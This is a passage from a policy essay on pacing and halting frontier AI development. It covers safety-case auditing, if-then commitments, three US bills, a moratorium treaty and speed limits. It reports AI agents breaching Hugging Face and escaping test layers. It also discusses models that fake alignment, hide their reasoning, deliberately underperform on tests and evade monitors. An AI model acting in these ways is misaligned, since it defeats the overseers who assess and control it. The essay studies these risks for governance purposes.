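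The tests can be dangerous too, because thorough elicitation creates the setup in which a model could do the most harm. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. The agents were working with fewer safeguards than a paying customer's would have had. Astra's success against 10 of the 22 internal-style targets suggests that the first layer of a test environment built to hold Sol would hold Astra much less well. (OpenAI says that it doesn't rely on that layer alone, and that further barriers stand behind it.)

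The critics therefore have the better argument about danger inside the company. OpenAI applied its strictest controls after it had seen the evidence, although its framework already allowed it to act on a forecast. Sol's High rating and the speed of progress since February would have supported such a forecast. The company has since moved at least one kind of check earlier. New Astra models have to pass alignment tests before staff can use them as coding agents, and their first period of use is restricted. OpenAI can't test a model's capabilities before the model exists, but it can put the security controls in place beforehand. The safe assumption for the run that it restarted on August 28 was that the model was Critical from the first day of training. By requiring the strictest controls for all Astra work, the company comes close to making that assumption.

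## Halting when a safety case is not accepted

OpenAI set the conditions for restarting Astra's training and then judged itself to have met them. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a popular proposal for slowing AI development in which outside auditors would make that judgement. A company that wants to deploy a model would first have to make a persuasive case that people will stay in control of it and that it will do no harm. If the auditors found the case unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns.

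Suppose a company argues that its new model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous, and the auditors object that the company tested the model with too few tokens. Development stops while the company repeats the tests with a larger token budget. If the score stays low, the auditors accept the case. If the score rises past the danger level, the company needs a different argument, perhaps that its monitoring would catch an attack, and the halt lasts until the auditors accept the new argument.

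### From if-then commitments to Anthropic's change of policy

The companies first made a similar promise without outside judges. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, traces the idea to early 2023, when METR developed it with advisers including Paul Christiano. A developer names the abilities it could not yet handle safely and the protections it would need for each. If a model reaches one of these abilities before the protections are in place, the company halts further development until they are. By February 2025, up to 20 companies had signed commitments, first made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, to write a policy of this kind.

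Painter, METR's policy director, thinks such commitments let people who disagree about the pace of AI agree on a plan. Someone who expects dangerous abilities to be decades away has little reason to object, because on that view the halt will never happen. The commitments also change priorities inside a company. Managers tend to see model development as essential to the business and safety as desirable but optional, until they realise that unfinished safety work could delay the next model. In Painter's experience, companies hired more security and safety staff as a result.

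As an exception, the early proposal let a company keep developing if it believed that the risk from AI was already intolerably high and that stopping would make things worse, for instance because developers in other countries had equally dangerous models. It would then have to notify the authorities, call for state intervention, and tell its staff and the public that the danger was imminent.

Anthropic relied on much the same reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause because rivals might keep going. The argument has some force, since a halt by one company does nothing about its rivals' models and may leave the most careless company in the lead. But every company in a race can say the same about the others, so a commitment with this exception restrains nobody in the situation it was written for. A lone halt also reduces some dangers that the argument doesn't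 account for, such as a company's own agents breaking out of a test environment.

Critics also dispute whether Anthropic has pushed for the state intervention that the escape clause called for. In October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and arguably made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim thought it read like a victory of business interests over safety concerns.

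If no company can stop alone without losing ground to its competitors, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds all of them. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. In a letter to the Senate the next day, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups went further and asked for binding government standards and independent audits of every advanced model, because companies decide how much voluntary agreements cover.

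### Who would have to prove what under three US bills

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear. The last row of the table is an inference from how each bill works.

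| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What the developer must do first | Meets no binding federal safety standard | Gets approval before release | Meets government safety standards |
| What stops a model | A government decision to block it | Lack of approval | Failing the standards, or a decision by the Commerce Secretary |
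| Who probably prevails if the evidence is unclear | The developer | The government | Depends on the standards |

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, comes closest to putting the burden of proof on developers, because they could not put a model on the market without approval. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would instead require the government to decide that a model was dangerous and then act. The SAFE AI Act combines the two approaches. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI was using Astra when it announced its doubt.

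None of the available descriptions of the bills specifies a required level of confidence. Hashim and colleagues write that the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that "seems unacceptably dangerous", and they mention no level of confidence for the other two bills. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) refers to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" when describing the SAFE AI Act's emergency power. Such a danger would have been hard to show for Astra on August 7, when OpenAI knew only that it could not rule the danger out.

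An earlier version of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026, July text) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition quantifies the harm but not the probability, so one official could reasonably take "material" to mean a 1% chance and another a 20% chance. If the estimated probability were 5%, the first would block the model and the second would allow its release.

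The July version accounted for model updates better than for the time between audits. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), it covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting later substantial modifications as well as the original training. A developer therefore couldn't escape the law by adding the last of the training in an update. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of that version, describes the independent audit for large developers as annual. If abilities double every four months and better elicitation could add another factor of two, a result that has to last a year needs a 16-fold safety margin.

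The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act would apply almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government would rely mainly on the emergency power, which requires evidence of serious danger. With a four-month doubling time, abilities would grow more than twentyfold in that period. Audits may start sooner, because the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

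### The case for making developers convince someone else

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else and profits from releasing it, while much of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people. It therefore makes sense for the developer to supply the evidence and for someone else to judge it. Deciding whether to halt each model based on its own safety case also avoids stopping harmless models and having to predict years ahead when AI will become dangerous.

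The halt also gives safety work time to catch up when it falls behind. The basic argument for restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, is that safety progress takes time and developers need enough of it at each stage. Safety-case-based pacing gives companies a commercial reason to invest early in monitoring and better tests, because doing so shortens their wait.

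In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR could only recommend that Anthropic add an answer option of "less than 1%" to its staff survey. An auditor able to stop development could have insisted on the change, and Anthropic might have written a better survey in the first place if it had expected to face such an auditor.

The same review shows a drawback of the rule. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but not because of Anthropic's evidence. An auditor who judged only the company's argument would have had to halt work on a model they believed was safe. That is a minor setback if the company can fix the problem with a new questionnaire in a week, but it could be an enormous one if nobody knows what would fix it.

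### Westover's objections

Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks developers are in the second position. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. The inability template doesn't work for such a model, so the developer has to show that the model would not try to cause harm or could not succeed if it tried. The evidence for both is weak. For example, Astra's clean record with OpenAI's decoy systems does not establish how it would behave elsewhere.

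Taken literally, the rule would then stop every leading developer indefinitely. Westover instead expects dangerous models to be approved, because safety cases will rest on confusing and controversial judgements and the pressure to keep going will be intense. An auditor does not formally need proof of danger to reject a case, but in practice someone about to halt a company with billions of dollars at stake will want concrete evidence. Westover doubts that risk assessments will supply it even when the risk is high.

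The option to resubmit makes this worse. If auditors wrongly accept an inadequate case 10% of the time, and a company keeps submitting one, the chance that it gets through within five independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

Real attempts are not independent. Auditors remember what was wrong last time, which lowers the figure, but the company also learns what persuades them. A law could reduce the problem by requiring companies to answer every earlier objection in writing and barring them from switching auditors after a refusal.

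The Opus 4 and Astra decisions are a partial reply. Both companies had vague criteria and commercial reasons to find their models harmless, yet both chose the more cautious classification. But neither decision kept the product off the market for long. They show that company staff can resist pressure when caution brings some expense and delay, but not that auditors would keep a company closed for a year.

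*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) offers a less demanding standard. It describes a safety case as a comprehensive assessment of the evidence, not a formal proof. For internal use, the safety case should show that the model adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems and other tools already available to the public. A developer might be able to show this for a modest update, but it would be much harder for a model like Astra, which was far better at hacking than its predecessor.

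Westover's next objection would hold even if the auditors had a magic box that always knew whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. A thief could steal an undeployed model, or the methods for building one, and use them without any safeguards. The SAFE AI Act draft partly answers this by requiring tests before internal use, and auditors could also demand evidence about security. But a safety case for one model does not cover ideas that would help a thief build a different one. (Westover concedes that poor security does not prove that companies should stop now. They might do better to continue until AI can help them secure their systems, and pause then.)

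The halt might also come too late. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, even though the brakes may work less well than expected. If governments needed a year to negotiate an international halt and abilities doubled every four months, abilities would grow eightfold before the halt began. Auditors could leave a wide safety margin by rejecting safety cases well before abilities reach the danger level, which would help, but this requires measurements that developers lack for many dangerous abilities.

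Stopping early also makes it easier to coordinate with others. A company that pauses now makes a visible sacrifice, which shows rivals and foreign governments that it is serious. A promise to stop later is harder to believe, especially now that Anthropic has withdrawn its commitment.

A rule that applies only to deployment could also give companies a reason to keep their best models private and to avoid tests in which a model might misbehave, so the public would know less about what AI can do. The three bills would weaken this incentive by having outsiders do at least some of the testing. The SAFE AI Act draft would weaken it most, because keeping a model private would not exempt it from tests.

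Westover lists two smaller problems. Without a clear standard, auditors or regulators might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. They might also impose too long a pause, which would delay the benefits of AI and could let an adversary build powerful systems first. A system based on case-by-case judgement can produce both lax and overly strict audits. Westover would prefer immediate limits on the use of AI in AI research, followed by an attempt at an international ban.

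A halting rule cannot be the only protection, because even perfect auditors would not prevent theft or a halt that comes too late. The evidence also affects how well auditors can resist pressure. An auditor who can point to a specific, published result can resist it more easily than one who has only a general sense of unease.

### Evidence before audits

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident, worries that the talk of audits is premature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their models are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. No company's public claims cover all the important questions. Companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests.

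Suppose a company claims that "our agents very rarely take unauthorised actions". Nobody can check that claim. The company could instead report that its agents worked through 10,000 sessions in October, that monitors flagged 12, and that staff confirmed unauthorised actions in three of those. It could also report that a second team read 500 randomly chosen unflagged sessions and found no unauthorised actions. An auditor could check each of these figures and work out how much uncertainty remains. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the unflagged sessions, or about 60, could still contain an unauthorised action that the monitors missed.

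Cotra therefore wants companies to produce and publish far more evidence before anyone relies on formal verification. Outside investigators can help by treating the subject as an open scientific problem. They would form hypotheses about what could go wrong and look for creative ways to test them, without limiting themselves to the claims in a company's safety case. They should then publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, for three reasons:

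- Companies could learn from one another's methods in enough detail to copy them, which social and legal obstacles make difficult in private.
- Scientists outside the industry could help to set standards. They stand to lose from a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff from moving fast.
- Readers could see whether an evaluator had done a good job, so a company would get less benefit from hiring a friendly one.

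The third reason relates to Westover's fear of a worthless stamp of approval. If auditors publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether they accepted the safety case after careful review or because of commercial pressure. Publishing the evidence would not remove that pressure, but it would expose an auditor who gave in to it.

Others have also noticed that audits are being planned before the methods for them are ready. Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including audits and evaluations of severe risks, rely on methods that "do not yet exist". Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A law that sets a date for the first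 audit therefore can't guarantee that auditors will know what to measure by then.

Companies can't publish everything, because they need to protect trade secrets and some details would help attackers. Cotra's team described its methods for the Hugging Face investigation but withheld its prompts and code. Building up evidence will also take time. Cotra says it is hard to establish a firm limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI that improves itself could suddenly become far more capable. Companies should therefore keep slowing down on their own when safety requires it. Westover likewise thinks the need to slow down is too urgent to wait for a mature science of risk assessment.

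### What a fuller report would contain

Delaney and colleagues' guide sets out what a developer could report about the models it uses internally. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Laws in California and New York require developers to report on the risks of internal use, and the EU's Code of Practice arguably does too, but they largely let the companies decide what to include. The guide organises the evidence around whether a model has the means, motive and opportunity to cause deliberate harm.

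| | Examples of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Means: could the model do it? | Hard benchmarks; the share of the company's real programming tasks it can complete; its ability to hide its reasoning | Models keep improving, and may underperform on purpose |
| Motive: would it try? | Behaviour when it seems to be unobserved; records of cheating; signs of deception in its internal activity | Models sometimes pretend to be aligned |
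| Opportunity: could it get away with it? | Its permissions; monitoring; attempts by testers to defeat the controls | Controls can fail in unforeseen ways |

Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about means to fail first, as inability arguments in cybersecurity already have. They think motive will matter most in the long run, since a very capable and widely used model will have the means and the opportunity. A good report therefore includes evidence on means, motive and opportunity.

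Multiplying the separate probabilities that a model has the means, the motive and the opportunity can understate the risk, because a model that is good at concealment could both hide its motive from testers and evade the monitors. If the three probabilities are 90%, 5% and 10%, their product is 0.45%. But if the chance of an opportunity is 50% for a model that has the means and the motive, the combined risk is 2.25%, five times as high. Auditors should ask whether one hidden failure could defeat several parts of the argument at once.

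The guide also covers employees who might steal or misuse a model. The evidence on this risk includes staff vetting, the number of people with each level of access, and records of security violations. Delaney and colleagues recommend sending this part to regulators confidentially, because a malicious insider could use it as a manual.

Several of their rules would make it harder to write a vague report. Developers should present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, explain why they left out any of the listed evidence, and describe their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. They should also report small incidents, such as an agent acquiring resources it did not need, before anyone knows whether these matter. If they survey staff about how much AI speeds up their work, they should pay attention to the wording, who took part, and how long people spent on each question.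 METR reviewed Anthropic's survey and found faults with the wording and with who took part.

The schedule for updating a safety case depends mainly on changes to the system. A system needs assessment if it is more capable than the company's public models, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes bad motives harder to rule out. If the system's means, motive or opportunity has increased since the last report, the developer has 14 days to send an updated safety case. A report every three months catches small changes that have added up.

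This would give auditors much of what Cotra finds missing, but it would not halt anything. The 14 days are also too long for a fast-moving danger, since the main attack on Hugging Face peaked within five days. To prevent such an attack, auditors would have to accept the case before staff gave the model tools and access to company systems.

The comparison with public models also needs a fixed baseline, as CodeBot's gate did. Otherwise, each release would raise the level of risk that counts as normal for the next.

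## Stopping until the science exists: moratorium proposals

A moratorium would halt every leading developer before anyone had made a safety argument, and would last until somebody showed that it was safe to continue, so the whole burden of proof would fall on those who want to continue. A safety-case rule instead halts one company at a time, after auditors have rejected its argument. Two proposals from late 2025 call for a moratorium. One is a single sentence that more than 70,000 people have signed, and the other is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI.

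### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the group of signatories as the broadest ever for an open letter about AI safety. It included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both left and right.

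Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The chatbots and coding agents now on sale fall short of that, so the ban would not apply to them. It is less clear which future models it would stop, because companies are working towards superintelligence by training a series of better models, and the Statement doesn't identify the first one that would be illegal. If a company promised that its next model would be only slightly better than Astra, a regulator would need a reliable forecast to object. The organisers mainly wanted to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, and a single sentence is enough for that.

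The scientific consensus condition is demanding because it concerns what *will* happen. Scientists could agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that companies in a race would use it. The Statement also doesn't specify whose agreement counts. A regulator could survey AI researchers, and might declare a consensus once 95% of them saw less than a 1% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents put that chance at 10% or higher.

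Such a survey would measure only opinion, though. A whole field can be wrong, especially if its members all rely on the same few tests or work for companies that would profit from a restart. I would trust a consensus much more if it rested on published evidence that sceptics had tried hard to refute.

Public support is easier to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, cites the organisers' own polling, in which 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. Repeating the poll every year would show whether opinion was changing. Someone would still have to decide which countries to poll, since a superintelligence built in one country would affect the others.

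### The draft treaty

One predecessor of MIRI's treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit computing because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Inspectors would therefore check how many arithmetic operations developers use in training.

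| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ operations | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| More than $10^{24}$ | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| More than $10^{23}$ of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from late 2024, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, three times the limit. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered only models trained with more than a hundred times the limit. Under these limits, people could keep using older models, including the 50 to 100 that already exceeded the limit in mid-2025, but could not train them much further.

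The treaty would presume that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. An accusing government would only have to show that the training run exceeded the limits, which is far easier than showing what the model would have been able to do.

Verification depends on chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones made by a few manufacturers. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. At full speed, 16 of these chips need about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations and two years to perform $10^{24}$, so a developer hiding a cluster just below the limit would make very slow progress.

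Limits on chips would soon fail if research continued, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after two years, and after three years even one chip would exceed the limit. A single invention can also bring a large saving at once, as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, saved about as much computing as two years of ordinary progress.

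The treaty therefore also bans research into more capable general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a new idea doesn't need a data centre visible to satellites. Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* and adds that each new idea makes any hidden computing more powerful.

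Scher and colleagues thought their treaty would work if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that it would need more invasive controls once existing models could cause a catastrophe in ordinary use or substantially automate AI research. OpenAI has since rated Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, and Anthropic has judged that AI made its research significantly faster. A new version of the treaty would probably have to monitor how people use the strongest existing models as well as how they train new ones, though neither finding proves that the current version is out of date.

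### What would end the halt

Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions for lifting the limits open. They suggest four:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a cautious development project under global monitoring.

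Governments might also want solutions to mass unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that the halt could last for decades. They caution against relying on AI to do the alignment research, which some people expect would make a short pause sufficient, because early systems might not be good enough and more capable ones might themselves be dangerous.

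A record of successful research is easier to check than a consensus, but researchers would have to build it using models the treaty allows. Suppose they predict how 20 new models will behave when given a chance to do harm, and get all 20 right. By the calculation behind the rule of three, their method could still fail on up to 14% of similar models. Bringing that limit below 1% would take 299 correct predictions in a row. Even then, the limit would not apply to a superintelligence, which would differ from the models tested.

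The treaty partly addresses this problem, because its technical body could authorise larger training runs for purposes such as safety evaluations. The body could raise the limit in small steps and continue only while the predictions remained correct. Researchers would then have evidence from models closer to the ones they care about, but each step would bring back some of the danger the halt was meant to avoid.

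The council in charge would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto a change, so the limits would stay in place if they disagreed about the evidence. This is an unusually clear default for when the evidence is inconclusive. But the veto also lets either government prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as expecting to lose the race that would follow.

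The halt could also end before anyone had met the conditions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might fear a rival's secret project enough to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves.

### From uncertainty to a halt

Supporters of a moratorium don't need to prove that superintelligence would be catastrophic. Their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can rule out that continued development will soon produce an AI able to kill or permanently disempower humanity.
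2. Nobody could undo that harm.
3. Waiting would reduce the risk by enough to justify its cost.
4. Governments can make every important developer wait.

If all four are true, development should stop until somebody can show that it is safe to continue.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Testers have been unable to rule out much narrower abilities in models they could examine, and nobody can examine a model that does not exist yet. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem* that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. They point to the board game Go, where AI went in one year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Go lends itself to sudden jumps because a program can play itself millions of times and every game has a clear result. But a developer who wants to continue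 would have to show that more dangerous abilities can't improve just as suddenly.

The second premise explains why ordinary regulation might not be enough. If a medical device injures patients, the FDA can withdraw it and demand better evidence for the next one, but a regulator who wrongly cleared an AI that killed everyone could not correct the mistake.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), formerly the chief scientist of AISI, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all at about 50%. Irving doesn't claim that this number is precise. It reflects several unresolved basic disputes about AI, and Irving doesn't expect anyone to settle them while there is still time to change course. Irving therefore calls for a pause now.

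In an interview with Tom Reed, Irving said that the companies' plans for aligning superintelligence might work, but that all the evidence for them comes from models still below human level in important respects. People can usually tell whether such a model has done good work, and correct it if not. Once they can't, models will increasingly supply the feedback that trains their successors. A method that worked under human supervision could then fail, and researchers can't test this in advance without building the kind of model that worries them.

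According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving thinks an AI could kill everyone with just four types of skill: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. Astra's hacking results and the coordination among agents in the Hugging Face incident show that current models have some of these skills. We don't know how much of each skill would be enough, or how an AI would get from hacking and persuasion to killing billions of people.

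Irving's argument is also a problem for the Statement on Superintelligence. If scientists can't settle these disputes until it is too late, a ban that lasts until they agree might never end. A pause helps only if it lets researchers learn things they would not learn in time during a race.

A rough calculation shows how much they would have to learn. Let $r$ be the amount by which one more year of waiting reduces the probability that AI kills everyone. Let $N$ be the number of people alive, and $L$ the number whom AI would have saved from other causes of death in that year. Counting only people alive today, another year of waiting saves lives on balance if

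$$rN > L.$$

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would have prevented a quarter of those deaths, $L$ is 15 million. With 8 billion people alive, $r$ then has to be at least about 0.2 percentage points. A five-year pause that lowered the risk from 50% to 40% would reduce it by 2 percentage points a year, ten times that minimum. If nobody learned anything during the pause, it would lead to 75 million preventable deaths without lowering the risk.

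The total risk does not appear in the formula, so a 10% risk that research could halve is a better reason for a temporary halt than a 50% risk that research could not change. The 50% risk might still be a reason never to build superintelligence. Anyone who also gives weight to future generations would accept a much smaller $r$.

### Where the critics disagree

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mainly disputes that waiting is worthwhile and that governments could enforce it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrict their models, so he wants them to slow down and take more care. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he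 believes that safe development is possible. In the earlier *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This reverses the burden of proof in moratorium proposals, whose supporters would stop development until they had convincing evidence that AI could be built safely. With evidence as poor as it is now, each side can hold its position for a long time. Amodei is right that care can reduce the risk, but it may not reduce it enough in the time available.

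Eli Lifland, who like Westover writes for the AI Futures Project, doubts that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China.

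Supporters of a moratorium largely agree that one country can't stop alone for long. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even a joint halt with China would gain only a couple of years if nobody enforced it in other countries.

Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, which would show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume research as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

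This fallback makes a pause much less risky, but it leaves little time for talks. If the United States started with a six-month lead and paused for four months to negotiate, it would resume with a two-month lead. China could drag out the talks to catch up, so the American government would need to decide beforehand what would count as a refusal, such as China not admitting inspectors by a certain date. But China also has a reason to negotiate in good faith, because a superintelligence that escaped American control would threaten it too.

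Katja Grace is much less worried about stopping too much. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) argues that the harm from over-regulation is tiny compared with the harm from under-regulation. Grace compares refusing a halt because it might last too long to being on fire and not wanting anyone to put it out, in case you never get warm again. Grace also thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about such a valuable technology.

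The comparison of lives saved and lost is convincing if a year's pause would reduce the risk by even one percentage point. On the earlier figures, that would save 80 million lives in expectation and lose 15 million. I find the argument about restarting weaker. People could want AI very much and still be unable to restart, because nobody knew how to produce the required evidence or because one of two governments used its veto.

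Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that AI will transform society as suddenly as the argument implies. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. For example, AI might discover drugs much faster, but the drugs would still need years of clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor set out a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

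Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want to make resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, central to AI safety. They take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, but in their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers written by leading AI agents.

Their argument about bottlenecks applies better to benefits than to attacks. A new drug helps nobody until regulators, doctors and patients cooperate, whereas an attacker doesn't need the victim's cooperation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so within days. Scher and colleagues add that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour attackers permanently. Even where defenders would eventually win, AI might be able to attack critical systems before anyone had strengthened them.

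A government could pursue both a halt and resilience. Resilience would still be valuable if a halt failed or never happened, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. But anyone who offers resilience as a reason to continue should also have to provide evidence for it. For a cyberattack on a power grid, that could mean showing, before models can carry out the attack, that the operator can restore electricity within a day.

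### When restraint backfires

Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee, thinks a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would restrain AI development quite a lot. Some people oppose restraint but admit that humanity might need it to survive, and Carlsmith thinks they have no plan for that situation. The case for "building the brakes", or creating the ability to stop, is therefore strong even for someone who doesn't want to stop yet.

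Carlsmith also lists ways in which restraint could make things worse:

- A few governments or institutions could gain too much power over AI.
- Authoritarian states could gain ground if they didn't stop.
- A badly designed halt could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.
- Progress could build up during the halt and arrive all at once afterwards, in a society that had not adapted to it.

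The last of these is called an "overhang". If the world's stock of AI chips tripled each year during a three-year halt, developers could start training runs 27 times as large on the day it ended. Raising the limit gradually would reduce this problem.

The danger of concentrating power is harder to avoid. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the treaty's monitoring, but think continuing AI development is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a good reply if the alternative is an unregulated race, but it is less convincing against a slower, regulated path in which many companies and countries still have capable models.

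Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", or halting progress, from "green-lighting", or approving further steps once they are safe enough. Green-lighting is harder internationally because inspectors have to examine what they approve and might learn their rivals' secrets. Under MIRI's treaty, a developer planning a monitored run would have to give the technical body access to all its training code and data, and the body would share information about the run with the United States and China. A company might accept this for a small model, but a restart would eventually involve the most valuable models in the world.

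Negotiators should try to agree on the tests for a restart before a halt begins, when neither side knows whose models will pass them first. Governments could instead halt first and work out how to approve a restart later, but Carlsmith warns that they might not have long, because questions about restarting could quickly become urgent if the halt was not fully effective.

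## Limiting the speed of gains instead of proving their absence

A speed limit would avoid the problem of restarting, because development would never stop. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) contrasts pausing AI with "pacing" it, which means choosing how fast development goes and slowing down when security and institutions can't keep up. Developers would still test their models at intervals, but a rule would limit how much a model could gain between tests, so nobody would have to forecast the gain.

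The margin formula for re-test intervals shows the attraction. There the margin depended on a doubling time that nobody can predict well. If a rule guarantees that a dangerous ability can't grow by more than a factor of $C$ between tests, the required margin is just

$$M = G \times C,$$

where $G$ is still the factor by which better elicitation could raise the result. If both are 2, a margin of 4 is enough, however fast the industry could otherwise have moved. The developer has to show that its model started far enough below the threshold and that it kept to the limit. (This can't help with a model that has already reached the threshold, as Astra has for cyberattacks.)

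Developers can find out how much a dangerous ability has grown only by testing a model after training it, so the main proposals limit something easier to control. They restrict how soon a new model can help with research, how much computing goes into research, or how well a model predicts text. Any of these limits would slow progress somewhat, but a fixed margin is safe only if the dangerous ability can't grow faster than the margin allows for.

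### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei opposes a pause, but in September 2026 he called on developers to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. His second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

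Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study. Today's models show many of them, so even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: put outside evaluators inside every leading company, coordinate limits among companies in democracies, and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

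In November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation. Lifland quotes the details of the first four.

- **Risk assessment:** companies assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
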